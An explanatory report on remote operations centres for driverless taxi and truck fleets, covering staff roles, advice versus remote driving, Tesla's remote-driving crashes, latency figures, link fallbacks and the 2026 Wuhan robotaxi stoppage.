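# Remote operations centres for driverless vehicle fleets: what they do, how they fail and how they are studied

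## What a remote operations centre does and who works there

A remote operations centre is the facility, or set of linked facilities, from which a company monitors and supports its driverless taxis, shuttles or trucks. Its staff answer requests from the vehicles' software, talk to passengers, deal with crashes and mark streets that the fleet should avoid. They do not normally drive the vehicles, and may be in a different city or country.

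Staff at a remote operations centre divide the work by role. In a common case, a driverless taxi with one passenger comes up behind a double-parked delivery van in a narrow street and can't pass without crossing the centre line. The taxi stops, and its software sends the centre a request with live camera pictures. A remote assistant, who answers such requests, studies the pictures and either approves a route round the van that the software has proposed or draws one. The software then drives the taxi along that route if the way is clear and otherwise keeps it stopped. Meanwhile, the impatient passenger presses a button, and someone in rider support answers by voice. A fleet monitor watching hundreds of taxis on another screen can see that this one has stopped, which isn't unusual unless two more stop in the same street. An incident team takes over if the taxi clips the van's open door, and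 a local crew drives out to fetch the taxi if it can't move at all.

Little has been published about these centres, as Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) note in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*. They wrote the review for a research collaborative that MITRE, an American non-profit, runs with vehicle companies. Their account of current practice draws on data from two centres and on what team members had seen while working at others. They describe the centres they visited as industry-leading, so their account probably fits big companies better than small ones.

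### Who is driving

A vehicle's automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive it. The system performs the driving task (the "dynamic driving task" in standards), which is steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road in real time, as traffic demands. The engineering body SAE International ranks driving automation from level 0 (no automation) to level 5. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it prompts them. At level 4 the system needs no such person as long as it stays within set limits. A level 5 system would have no such limits. Today's driverless taxis and trucks are level 4.

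Those limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, cover things like the streets, speeds, weather and hours in which the vehicle may drive itself. They can shrink suddenly, as they did in November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways because its taxis had entered active construction zones several times. Waymo then halted freeway trips across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

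When the vehicle cannot or should not continue, the system has to bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A level 4 system must do this without human help. The best place to stop may be a kerb or a hard shoulder, but it can also be the vehicle's current lane. A taxi stopped in a traffic lane may be at little risk of a crash but still block a fire engine.

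### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote staff can do three kinds of work. Remote monitoring means watching vehicles and fleet data without sending anything back. Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information, approval or advice while its automated driving system keeps driving. Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle directly. Rudin and colleagues define assistance strictly, so that the assistant is never responsible for the driving task and a conversation with a passenger doesn't count.

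People confuse remote monitoring, assistance and driving partly because they look the same from the street. When a taxi stands still for a minute and then pulls away, a bystander can't tell whether someone approved a route, steered it by hand or did nothing. The same person may also do more than one of these tasks from the same desk, and in some fleets monitoring and assistance overlap, depending on the size of the fleet and of the centre. Assistance can also resemble driving, because an assistant who draws a path round a van has decided where the vehicle will go, even though the system does all the steering and can refuse the path.

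"Teleoperation" can mean anything from a glance at a camera feed to full remote driving, so a claim about it means little until the speaker says which. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company has no remote drivers, and that its assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle but respond to specific requests with advice that the driving system may use or reject. The company also objects to comparisons with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. Yet Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) lists "teleoperators" among the things the company would need in order to grow, and many readers will take that word to mean remote drivers.

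### The people in the centre

Rudin and colleagues contrast the remote assistant's job with that of an air traffic controller, who talks by radio to a trained pilot in the aircraft. The pilot can see what is happening and take the controls. A driverless taxi has nobody like that on board, so the assistant has to understand the scene from the vehicle's own sensors, and the automated driving system has to carry out the assistant's decisions.

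Rider support staff help the passengers inside the vehicle. Passengers reach them through a tablet or a button, and staff can also start a call themselves, for instance to ask someone to fasten a seatbelt. Much of the work is routine, such as changing a destination or explaining how something in the vehicle works. The same staff also guide frightened passengers when someone falls ill or a police officer comes to the window. They sometimes speak to people outside the vehicle too, including emergency responders.

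Fleet monitors watch the whole fleet through dashboards and data feeds, and information flows mostly from vehicle to centre. They can spot patterns that a remote assistant handling one request at a time would miss, such as several vehicles stopping near the same junction. Such a pattern may call for an avoidance area, a zone on the map that the centre tells the fleet to stay out of.

The incident team detects incidents, which need not be collisions, limits the damage, works out the cause and tracks the problem until it is fixed. At Waymo the nearest equivalent is the Event Response Team, which works only from the United States and is certified to coordinate with emergency responders and carry out post-crash procedures. Waymo counts this team as part of remote assistance, so its February 2026 figure of about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles includes people whom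 another company might list separately. Job titles differ across the industry, so comparing headcounts requires checking which roles each one includes.

A shift manager supervises the frontline staff, keeps the desks covered, moves people to where work is piling up and makes the decisions that affect more than one vehicle. Rudin and colleagues found that some companies use contracting agencies for large parts of the centre, including shift-level managers. Contracting lets a company grow quickly and write its standards into a service agreement, but it is less suited to a technology whose tools and procedures change often, because every change has to go through the agency before it reaches the person at the desk.

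Local crews work outside the centre. They recover, clean and repair vehicles, and they know the city. Remote staff cannot replace them. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, people had to remove about 60 stranded Waymo taxis from the roads by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation.

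### From one operator per car to a round-the-clock organisation

The first centres were small and simple, with one remote operator for each of a company's few test vehicles. As the companies began to carry paying passengers in more cities, they added rider support, incident response, security, route planning and layers of management, and kept the centres running all night. Rudin and colleagues describe this growth as mostly organic, with companies making room in the existing building for each new need as it came up.

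Some centres grew this way without much trouble, but others now have to work around decisions that made sense for ten cars. Their room layouts prevent different teams from seeing the same information at the same time. Developers often built the tools for remote assistance and rider support to prove that the basic function worked and thought about measurement afterwards, so managers may struggle to find out how long requests take. Many centres also still have to divide their staff between supporting engineers who test new features and supporting the commercial service. According to the same review, product and engineering teams sometimes regard the centre as an aid to testing, which matters when budgets are set.

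Nobody has yet worked out how many centres a growing fleet should have. Many companies run a few central ones, while others put one next to each place they serve. A new site in Dubai is closer to the second approach. Baidu (2026), the Chinese technology company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi service, announced in January that it had opened a 2,000-square-metre hub there, its first outside China, with charging and maintenance on site. It expects the hub to become the command centre for a planned fleet of more than 1,000 vehicles. A local centre puts the remote staff and the recovery crew in the same building, but a company that expands to many cities may not want a centre in each.

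### Taxis, shuttles and trucks

Most of what companies have published concerns robotaxis, but the work differs for other fleets. Shuttles tend to run in small numbers on short, fixed routes at low speed, so staff can get to know every stop, and one person may cover several of the roles above. But shuttle passengers share the cabin with strangers and may be standing, so rider support has different concerns than it does with taxis.

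Remote assistance is harder to provide for trucks than for taxis. Developers have said that it happens while the vehicle is at a complete stop, which is usually tolerable for a taxi on a city street. But if a truck at motorway speed stopped in its lane to wait for an answer, it would create the danger that the stop is meant to avoid. Rudin and colleagues therefore want companies to plan for remote input to vehicles that are still moving.

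Even a truck that has reached the shoulder raises a problem that taxi centres don't face. American rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out warning triangles, and a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that in 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration agreed to let such trucks use warning beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of independent truckers and safety groups. A stopped truck may still need a recovery crew, and on a long rural route the nearest one may be far away.

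A truck centre also has different customers. It deals with carriers and shippers who want to know when a load will arrive, and sometimes the customer owns the truck. Charger Logistics, a haulage company, has agreed to own and operate 500 trucks equipped with the driving system of Aurora, the American driverless-truck developer. When one company builds the driving system and another runs the fleet, someone has to decide which of them staffs each desk. Rudin and colleagues call this division between developer and operator critical and leave it to later research.

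### How large the fleets are

The companies count in different ways, so the figures rank them only roughly. Waymo's figure is the firmest because it comes from a recall of its entire driverless fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, 50% more than the fleet had in February. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports that the service has spread to 15 markets and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Stumpf, citing the news site Semafor, gives the company's targets as 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The 2026 target looks out of reach.

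Tesla's figure comes from the public register of automated vehicles in Texas, where Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 on 25 November. The register had listed 42 in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Registration shows only that a company is allowed to run a vehicle. More than half of the registered Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, and Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) noted that in mid-November Tesla was still offering the public rides in them only in Austin. A centre therefore probably has to support well under 1,556 Teslas on a given evening.

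Zoox, which Amazon owns, recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 for a software fix, according to Ubergizmo's *Amazon’s Zoox Recalls Entire Robotaxi Fleet to Fix Smoke Detection Flaw* (2026). Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reported a federal exemption that lets the company deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

Baidu (2026) told investors that Apollo Go operated in 30 cities as of October and that its vehicles had covered more than 390 million kilometres, but did not say how many vehicles it had. The number of rides allows a rough comparison with Waymo. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless trips in the first quarter of the year, or about 250,000 a week, when Waymo was giving over 400,000 a week. Apollo Go's centres therefore support one of the largest services in the world.

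Aurora told shareholders in October that it expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. According to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*, it plans to have 1,000 by the end of 2027.

### When the centre matters to safety

A remote operations centre is meant to keep the service running, so that trips finish on time and stuck vehicles get moving again, while the automated driving system handles safety. Rudin and colleagues write that early centres may also affect how safely vehicles behave, and that the line between safety-critical work and other work is "not well-defined". They advise treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk.

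Waymo's description, by contrast, suggests that an assistant's mistake should cause nothing worse than a delay if the driving system can reject any advice it receives. This argument covers many cases, such as a suggested path that would run into a parked car the sensors can plainly see. It is weaker where the system sent the request because it could not settle something by itself. When an assistant confirms what an object in the road is, or tells the system that a lane is open, the system may have little information of its own to check the answer against.

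A centre can also do harm by not answering, even if its staff never give bad advice. GSMinfo reports that during the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo taxis stopped where they were and needed help from remote staff, who already had more requests than they could handle. It also reports that firefighters on their way to the burning substation lost several minutes getting past one of the stuck vehicles. This raises the question of when a centre is critical to safety if the vehicle is responsible for driving.

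## Deciding what remote staff may do to the vehicle: advice or control

A centre's importance to safety depends mostly on what the company allows its staff to do to the vehicle. Someone who can steer it from a desk has many more ways to cause a crash than an assistant who can only confirm a route that the software has proposed. Companies have made very different choices about how much control to allow, and Tesla has reported crashes to the US government in which a remote employee was driving.

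### From approving a route to steering the car

Rudin and colleagues divide remote assistance into approval, input and request. In an approval, the software offers one or more options, and the assistant confirms or picks one. The options might be routes round the double-parked van, labels for an object in the road or nearby pick-up points. The automated driving system performs the driving task throughout. The assistant can reject every option, and the system can hold back from an approved manoeuvre if the road is no longer clear.

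An input requires more from the assistant, who has to supply the answer instead of choosing one. For the same van, the assistant would draw a path or place waypoints (points for the vehicle to pass through). The assistant would identify the object without a suggestion from the software. The system still drives, and it has to carry out the input safely or determine that it can't.

Staff in the centre make a request when they want the vehicle to stop, take the passenger to a new address or keep out of an avoidance area, even though it hasn't called for help. The driving system still performs the driving task and works out how to comply. Refusal is more of a problem here than with a suggested path. If staff see smoke coming from under a taxi, it ought to stop even though its sensors have detected nothing wrong, and the system should choose only where and how. Rudin and colleagues want staff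 to be able to see, without ambiguity, when the vehicle can take guidance, when it is acting on it and when it can't comply.

In remote driving, the person at the desk drives the vehicle. The software can prevent this mainly by withholding control before the handover, for example when the connection is poor. After the handover, it can still limit the speed, but the person chooses where the vehicle goes.

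### What each company allows

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies what their remote staff may do. Their replies come down to this:

| Company | What remote staff may do | What the driving system may do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Act on it only if it finds a safe way |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | Reject, adjust or delay them |
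| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the vehicle to move or stop | Carry out a manoeuvre only if it is safe |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Override input that creates a risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Determine whether and how to follow it |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths; in one rare case, prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward | Reject unsafe paths |
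| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Grant or withhold direct control |

The strictest designs give staff no way to drive the vehicle remotely. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that nobody, whether employee or intruder, can operate an Aurora truck's steering, brakes or accelerator from a distance. May Mobility, a Michigan developer, said much the same about its own vehicles. Such a design protects better than a rule against remote driving, which a tired employee or an intruder with a stolen password could break.

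Waymo has no remote drivers, but its letter to Markey describes a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a taxi has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team could use the tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo calls it an additional safeguard, though a person using it would be deciding when the vehicle moves and roughly where to. Waymo also reported that TÜV SÜD, a certification firm, audited its programme in 2025 and checked, among other things, whether the work was assistance and not remote driving.

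Tesla allows remote staff to drive the car, which its letter describes as a final step after they have exhausted every other option. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts any commands.

Remote staff at Baidu's Apollo Go can probably drive the taxis, but exactly what they may do is harder to establish. Miller (2026) writes in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* that Baidu and WeRide, another Chinese robotaxi company, employ remote operators who can drive the vehicles. Waymo likewise told Markey that some American and Chinese companies use remote driving. The first claim comes from a newsletter and the second from a competitor that benefits from the contrast. Neither source gives a speed limit or the frequency of remote driving.

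The German company Vay routinely uses remote drivers to bring empty hire cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves. The choice between advice and control hardly arises, because the cars have no automated driving system to advise.

### The case for advice

When remote staff can only advise, the vehicle makes every urgent decision itself. If a child runs into the road, the vehicle's sensors detect the movement and its software brakes without waiting for a signal to travel to a centre and back. The assistant can therefore respond slowly, or see an out-of-date picture, without causing a collision. Zoox made this point to Markey, writing that its taxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is on the road. In an example from Waymo, an assistant suggested a route, but the taxi waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road had cleared, the taxi backed up to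 make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the taxi did so.

Waymo says its system resolves the vast majority of requests for help before a remote assistant replies, partly because it sends them even when it could confidently proceed. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how much the taxis depend on people. This also suggests that the requests that do wait for an answer include the harder ones.

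Miller gives an example of how a vehicle can check the advice it receives. Someone has knocked over some of the cones in a construction zone, so the software can't tell which lane is open. The remote assistant looks at the camera feeds and advises that the left lane is open. The software compares this advice with its own view of the lane. If they agree, the vehicle proceeds; if not, it can request clarification or stay where it is.

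A vehicle that checks remote advice against its sensors can still accept bad advice. If the left lane is empty because a road worker has just closed it, the sensors will show a clear lane and advice to use it will pass the check. A Waymo taxi in Austin drove past a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered its query about the bus.

The other drawback of limiting remote staff to advice is that the vehicle may stay stuck. If the software rejects every path, or nobody can find one, someone has to go to the vehicle. Motional leaves the vehicle in a minimal risk condition and may dispatch a field crew. That is tolerable for one taxi in a side street but not for dozens at once, as San Francisco's power cut showed.

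Better software should reduce the problem. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, because its vehicles had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. But these are shares of all remote interactions, and the company didn't say whether the total had fallen.

### Remote driving and its crashes

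Tesla argues that remote driving lets staff move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a recovery crew. This is a good argument when a single car is blocking a junction, but a weaker one when a whole fleet stops, because each remote driver can move only one car at a time.

A remote driver also has to see enough of the vehicle's surroundings. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists the handicaps of remote driving as delay on the cellular link, a limited sense of the surroundings and no physical feel for the vehicle. Someone in the driving seat would feel a wheel touch a kerb, but a remote driver may have to rely on the video, if a camera covers that corner.

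Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found five reports in which a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely:

| Date and place | Speed | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph | The car would not go forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | Minor injuries to the safety monitor |
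| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph | The remote driver took over to help with navigation and drove straight into a temporary construction barricade | Scraped wing and tyre |
| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph | While leaving a dead-end road, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | Minor damage |
| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV. The remote driver moved forward and touched the SUV | Property damage |
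| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph | In an alley with a utility pole on one side and a dumpster on the other, the car hit the dumpster | Property damage |

The safety monitor, an employee who rode in the car, did not need to stay in hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. At least four of the five cars had no passengers. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports this for the first two, and Lambert for the last two. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, still counted five of these crashes on 24 November, out of 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025.

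Companies file these reports only after a crash, so they leave out remote takeovers that ended safely. That is why every takeover in them ended in a collision, a fact that Lambert emphasises. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate. Markey called that refusal "especially concerning", as Futurism reports. Even with a rate, a comparison with ordinary drivers would be unfair, because remote drivers get the cars that the software couldn't move, in situations that would be difficult for anyone, such as a gap between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV.

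In all five reported crashes, the car hit something fixed or parked at very low speed, and in four of them it had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote driver took over. This is consistent with remote drivers struggling to judge the space close around the car. A 10 mph limit keeps the damage small but doesn't prevent these collisions. The January crash also fits poorly with Tesla's description of remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the safety monitor requested help with navigation, and the remote driver took over and continued along the street. Nothing in the account suggests that the car was in a dangerous position or that staff had tried anything else first.

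These crashes are easy to miss in the federal data. On the form for January, Tesla recorded the driving system as engaged and the type of operator as "None". The remote driver appears only in the written account, which the public couldn't read until Tesla stopped redacting its accounts in May 2026. Motorhead found the same omission in one other report, so a count from the coded fields alone would find three crashes instead of five. Markey had asked all seven companies about crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla's reply in March didn't answer the question, although two such crashes had already happened. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential, and Motional said it had no such crashes.

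Motorhead also reviewed more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none that described a remote driver at the controls. This fits what those companies say about their designs. It doesn't show that advice leads to fewer crashes than remote driving, because a crash that followed bad advice would count as a crash of the driving system, and readers would learn of the advice only if the company mentioned it.

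### Can a person at a desk replace a person in the vehicle?

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), a Coventry University review of research on remote vehicle work, makes the most general challenge to remote operation. It disputes the assumption behind much of that research that a company can replace the standby driver or safety officer in the vehicle with a remote operator. The review argues that the remote job is fundamentally different. Because the link adds delay and sometimes fails, and the operator's attention is split, the operator understands the scene less well, works harder and is less likely to step in on time. Some commercial plans would nonetheless have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles. The review accepts that remote operation is technically possible, but says designers and regulators should ask which remote jobs are suitable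 for people at all.

An earlier study also led by Coventry University, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reported that one person can safely monitor up to five vehicles, a far lower number.

The companies had in effect already answered the review in their letters to Markey. The developers that rely on advice say that the automated driving system has replaced the standby driver, and that the person at the desk has a different and smaller job. Waymo's assistants only answer requests, and Zoox wrote that its staff are not "in the loop" until the vehicle sends one. On this view, a limit of five or even 30 vehicles per person applies only to staff who have to keep watch. Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each remote assistant on duty in February, which would be reckless if those assistants were meant to prevent collisions.

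This resolves the worry about stepping in on time, provided that the driving system really can manage alone. It doesn't resolve the worry about understanding the scene, because an assistant who joins for a few seconds, without having seen what led up to the stop, may misread the scene just as a remote driver would. It also doesn't help Tesla when one of its employees is driving. In that case the review's objection applies in full, and the five crashes are the sort we would expect if it is right, although without a crash rate they can only illustrate the argument.

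### Why a truck at motorway speed is harder

Motional told Markey that most of its remote interactions happen when the vehicle is stationary or moving very slowly. A truck can't safely stop in a motorway lane to wait for an answer, and at 65 mph it covers about 29 metres a second. Waymo puts its average response time at "a matter of seconds". If that meant ten seconds, the truck would travel 290 metres before the advice arrived, and by then it would either have reached the problem or have had to deal with it without help.

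Rudin and colleagues propose a "soft stop". If a truck's sensors pick up an unknown object far ahead, the software alerts an assistant at once and begins to slow the truck in steps. This gives the assistant time to understand the scene and lets the traffic behind the truck go around it. If the assistant doesn't answer within a safe period, the truck pulls over and sends a second request once it has stopped.

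The soft stop depends on detecting the problem early and on having somewhere to pull over. Roadworks are among the more likely reasons a truck would need help, and they often close the shoulder. A slow truck in a fast lane is also a hazard, though a smaller one than a stationary truck.

Remote driving doesn't solve the problem either. Tesla allows it to start only at 2 mph or less and limits it to 10 mph. Waymo gives a one-way delay of a quarter of a second for its overseas staff. Even with that delay, a truck at motorway speed would move about seven metres before the remote driver saw the picture, and further before any correction reached it.

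Aurora therefore requires that the truck stay safe even when no answer arrives, for example by pulling off the freeway by itself. This gives the driving system almost all the responsibility for safety, which is probably right at freeway speed. It doesn't help a truck that has already stopped in a live lane and can't move itself. Waymo built its 2 mph tool for a taxi in nearly that position, but Aurora's design rules out such a tool, so the truck would have to stay there until a crew arrived.

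## Keeping the link and the centre working and secure

Everything remote staff do for the vehicles depends on a wireless connection, usually through public mobile networks. The connection adds a delay and sometimes drops. A centre can also lose power or the use of its building, and a fault in the servers between the staff and the vehicles can affect a whole fleet at once. An intruder could try to misuse the connection, the centre or the servers.

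### Where the delay comes from

A picture of the road goes through several steps before a remote assistant sees it. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, so something that happens just after one picture may not be captured until the next, up to 33 milliseconds (ms) later. An encoder in the vehicle then compresses the video, because several uncompressed camera feeds would overload a mobile connection. A modem sends the compressed video to a mast, and from there it travels over the phone network and the internet to the company's servers and on to the centre. A computer at the desk decodes the video, and the screen shows it at the next refresh.

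The person then has to notice what matters and decide what to do. The answer goes back along much the same route, and the vehicle's computer checks it before the vehicle moves.

Latency is the delay on the link. It can be measured in one direction or as a round trip, which excludes the operator's thinking time. The mobile network is usually the least predictable part of the link, because a vehicle shares each mast with nearby phones and its signal weakens behind tall buildings. When capacity runs short, video is delayed in a queue.

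### The figures companies gave

Senator Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out the answers, some of which came in follow-up correspondence:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
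| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

These figures are not comparable enough to rank the companies closely. The companies may have measured delay between different points, and the worst-case figures are not labelled as one-way or round-trip, though they are presumably one-way. A typical delay is also a poor guide to the worst case. May Mobility has one of the fastest links in the table, but its worst-case delay is at least three and a half times its usual delay.

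Motional's two figures probably differ so much because the taxi sends video and receives short instructions. Mobile networks also tend to give more capacity to downloads than to uploads, which doesn't suit a taxi sending live video.

Waymo and the senator's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues in its letter that the route through the network matters much more, since its two American sites are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that the overseas figure is two-thirds higher. Both are right, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. A thousand miles therefore adds only 8 ms, which other delays can easily mask, but the 12,000 km or so to the Philippines adds at least 60 ms, more than half of the gap between Waymo's American and overseas figures.

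### Driving through a delay

A remote driver reacts to a picture that is already old, and the reaction then takes time to reach the vehicle. Before the brakes begin to act, the vehicle covers this distance:

distance = speed × (round-trip latency + human reaction time)

Motional's figures add up to a round trip of 0.38 seconds. Motional doesn't allow remote driving, but its link is a reasonable example of what a remote driver might have to work with. With a reaction time of one second, the distances are:

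| Speed | Driver in the vehicle | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 6.2 m |
| 30 mph | 13.4 m | 18.5 m |
| 65 mph | 29 m | 40 m |

The braking distance comes on top. At 30 mph on a dry road, firm braking takes roughly another 13 metres.

The same delay affects steering. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left corrects to the right, but the car has drifted further by the time the correction arrives, and the driver doesn't see its effect until later still. The driver naturally adds more steering in the meantime, which proves too much. Slowing down is the simplest remedy, because the car then travels less far before the driver sees the result of each correction.

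Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving makes sense given this delay. If its link is like Motional's, a car at that speed travels less than two metres during the delay. Low speed helps less where gaps are small. At 1 mph, the speed at which a remotely driven Tesla hit a dumpster in an Austin alley, a car travels about 17 cm during a 0.38-second delay, which is tolerable with half a metre of clearance but not with 10 cm. It is impossible to judge whether delay contributed to that crash without knowing Tesla's latency.

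Experimental evidence on how much delay is too much is thin. Markey's office relies on a single 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving?*, for the claim that 300 ms of latency can make remote driving dangerous. The office doesn't specify whether this is one-way or round-trip latency. If it is round-trip, Waymo's American link is already at the threshold and Motional's is over it. If it is one-way, only Motional's video feed reaches it. The figure is a useful warning that fractions of a second matter, but a regulator couldn't turn it into a limit without knowing what the drivers in the study had to do and how fast they were going.

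### Old pictures and stopped vehicles

When a vehicle has stopped to ask for advice, the speed in the formula is zero, so it travels no distance during the delay. The danger is that the scene changes after the camera has recorded it, and the person's thinking time adds much more to this risk than the link's delay does. If an assistant studies the pictures for five seconds and the link adds 0.4 seconds, a pedestrian at a normal walking pace covers about 7.5 metres in that time, enough to cross two lanes. Halving the latency would shorten that distance by only about 30 cm.

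Markey's office therefore goes too far when it treats the range of latencies as proof of serious risk. It imagines a vehicle in sudden danger that needs guidance within milliseconds, but developers that rely on advice leave such emergencies to the driving system. The argument would apply much better to Tesla's remote driving. The office concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. It also asks whether an outdated picture contributed to the school bus error in Austin, but offers no evidence that it did.

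The main protection against advice based on an outdated picture is the driving system's own check before it acts. May Mobility also blocks commands that have expired. This helps when the driving system doesn't recognise what a change means, for instance if a police officer starts directing traffic just after an assistant has approved a turn. If the approval lapses after a few seconds, the vehicle has to request it again.

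### When the link weakens or drops

Rudin and colleagues recommend a series of fallbacks, several of them drawn from police and fire departments' use of drones as first responders. The vehicle should have more than one way to reach the centre, such as modems on two or three mobile networks or a satellite connection. This helps where one company has no signal, but it helps less in a disaster, when rival networks can lose power together.

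If only a weak connection remains, the vehicle can send just basic data on its position, speed and faults, which needs very little capacity. The centre can then track the vehicle while its modem looks for a better connection. But this data isn't enough for staff to advise on a route round an obstacle such as a van, which they would need to see. A vehicle in this state should therefore avoid places where it is likely to need help, and Rudin and colleagues suggest that its route planner take signal strength into account. Companies can build a coverage map by having their vehicles record the signal as they drive, since checking every street by hand would be impractical once a service covers whole cities.

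A vehicle that loses its connection completely has to act without remote help. According to the companies' letters, Waymo's taxis can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Zoox's can also pull over unaided. Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in one, then come to a controlled stop. Nuro says its vehicles will reach a "safe state" but doesn't describe it. If the vehicle can't start moving again, a recovery crew has to fetch it, and Rudin and colleagues advise stationing crews near likely trouble spots.

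Markey's office sees these stops as a sign that the vehicles depend on their remote staff. Motional says it stops its vehicles out of caution and to keep track of them. There is some truth in both. A vehicle may be able to drive without a connection, but the company then can't hear a passenger who has fallen ill or find out that the vehicle is stuck.

A link failure is worse during remote driving because the car loses its driver. Tesla's letter doesn't describe what the car does if the connection fails partway through a manoeuvre. At 10 mph, the car would travel about four and a half metres for every second the software took to detect the failure.

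### The night Apollo Go stopped in Wuhan

A company's choice of fallback matters most when many vehicles need it at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan, a city in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin, 2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*), and other estimates run from 80 to about 200. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Other vehicles hit several of the taxis from behind, but nobody was injured.

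The car doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. One passenger described pressing the emergency button repeatedly and being cut off each time, then making more than 20 calls before customer service answered, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A livestreamer got through after half an hour, and customer service asked him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a safe place, he said in Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). Other passengers waited for almost two hours.

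The police blamed a "system failure", a term that could describe almost any fault. In late July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause. According to Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and their software responded with a minimal-risk strategy that stopped them on the spot. Carscoops (2026) instead cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers sent the cars a command to stop immediately and collect data.

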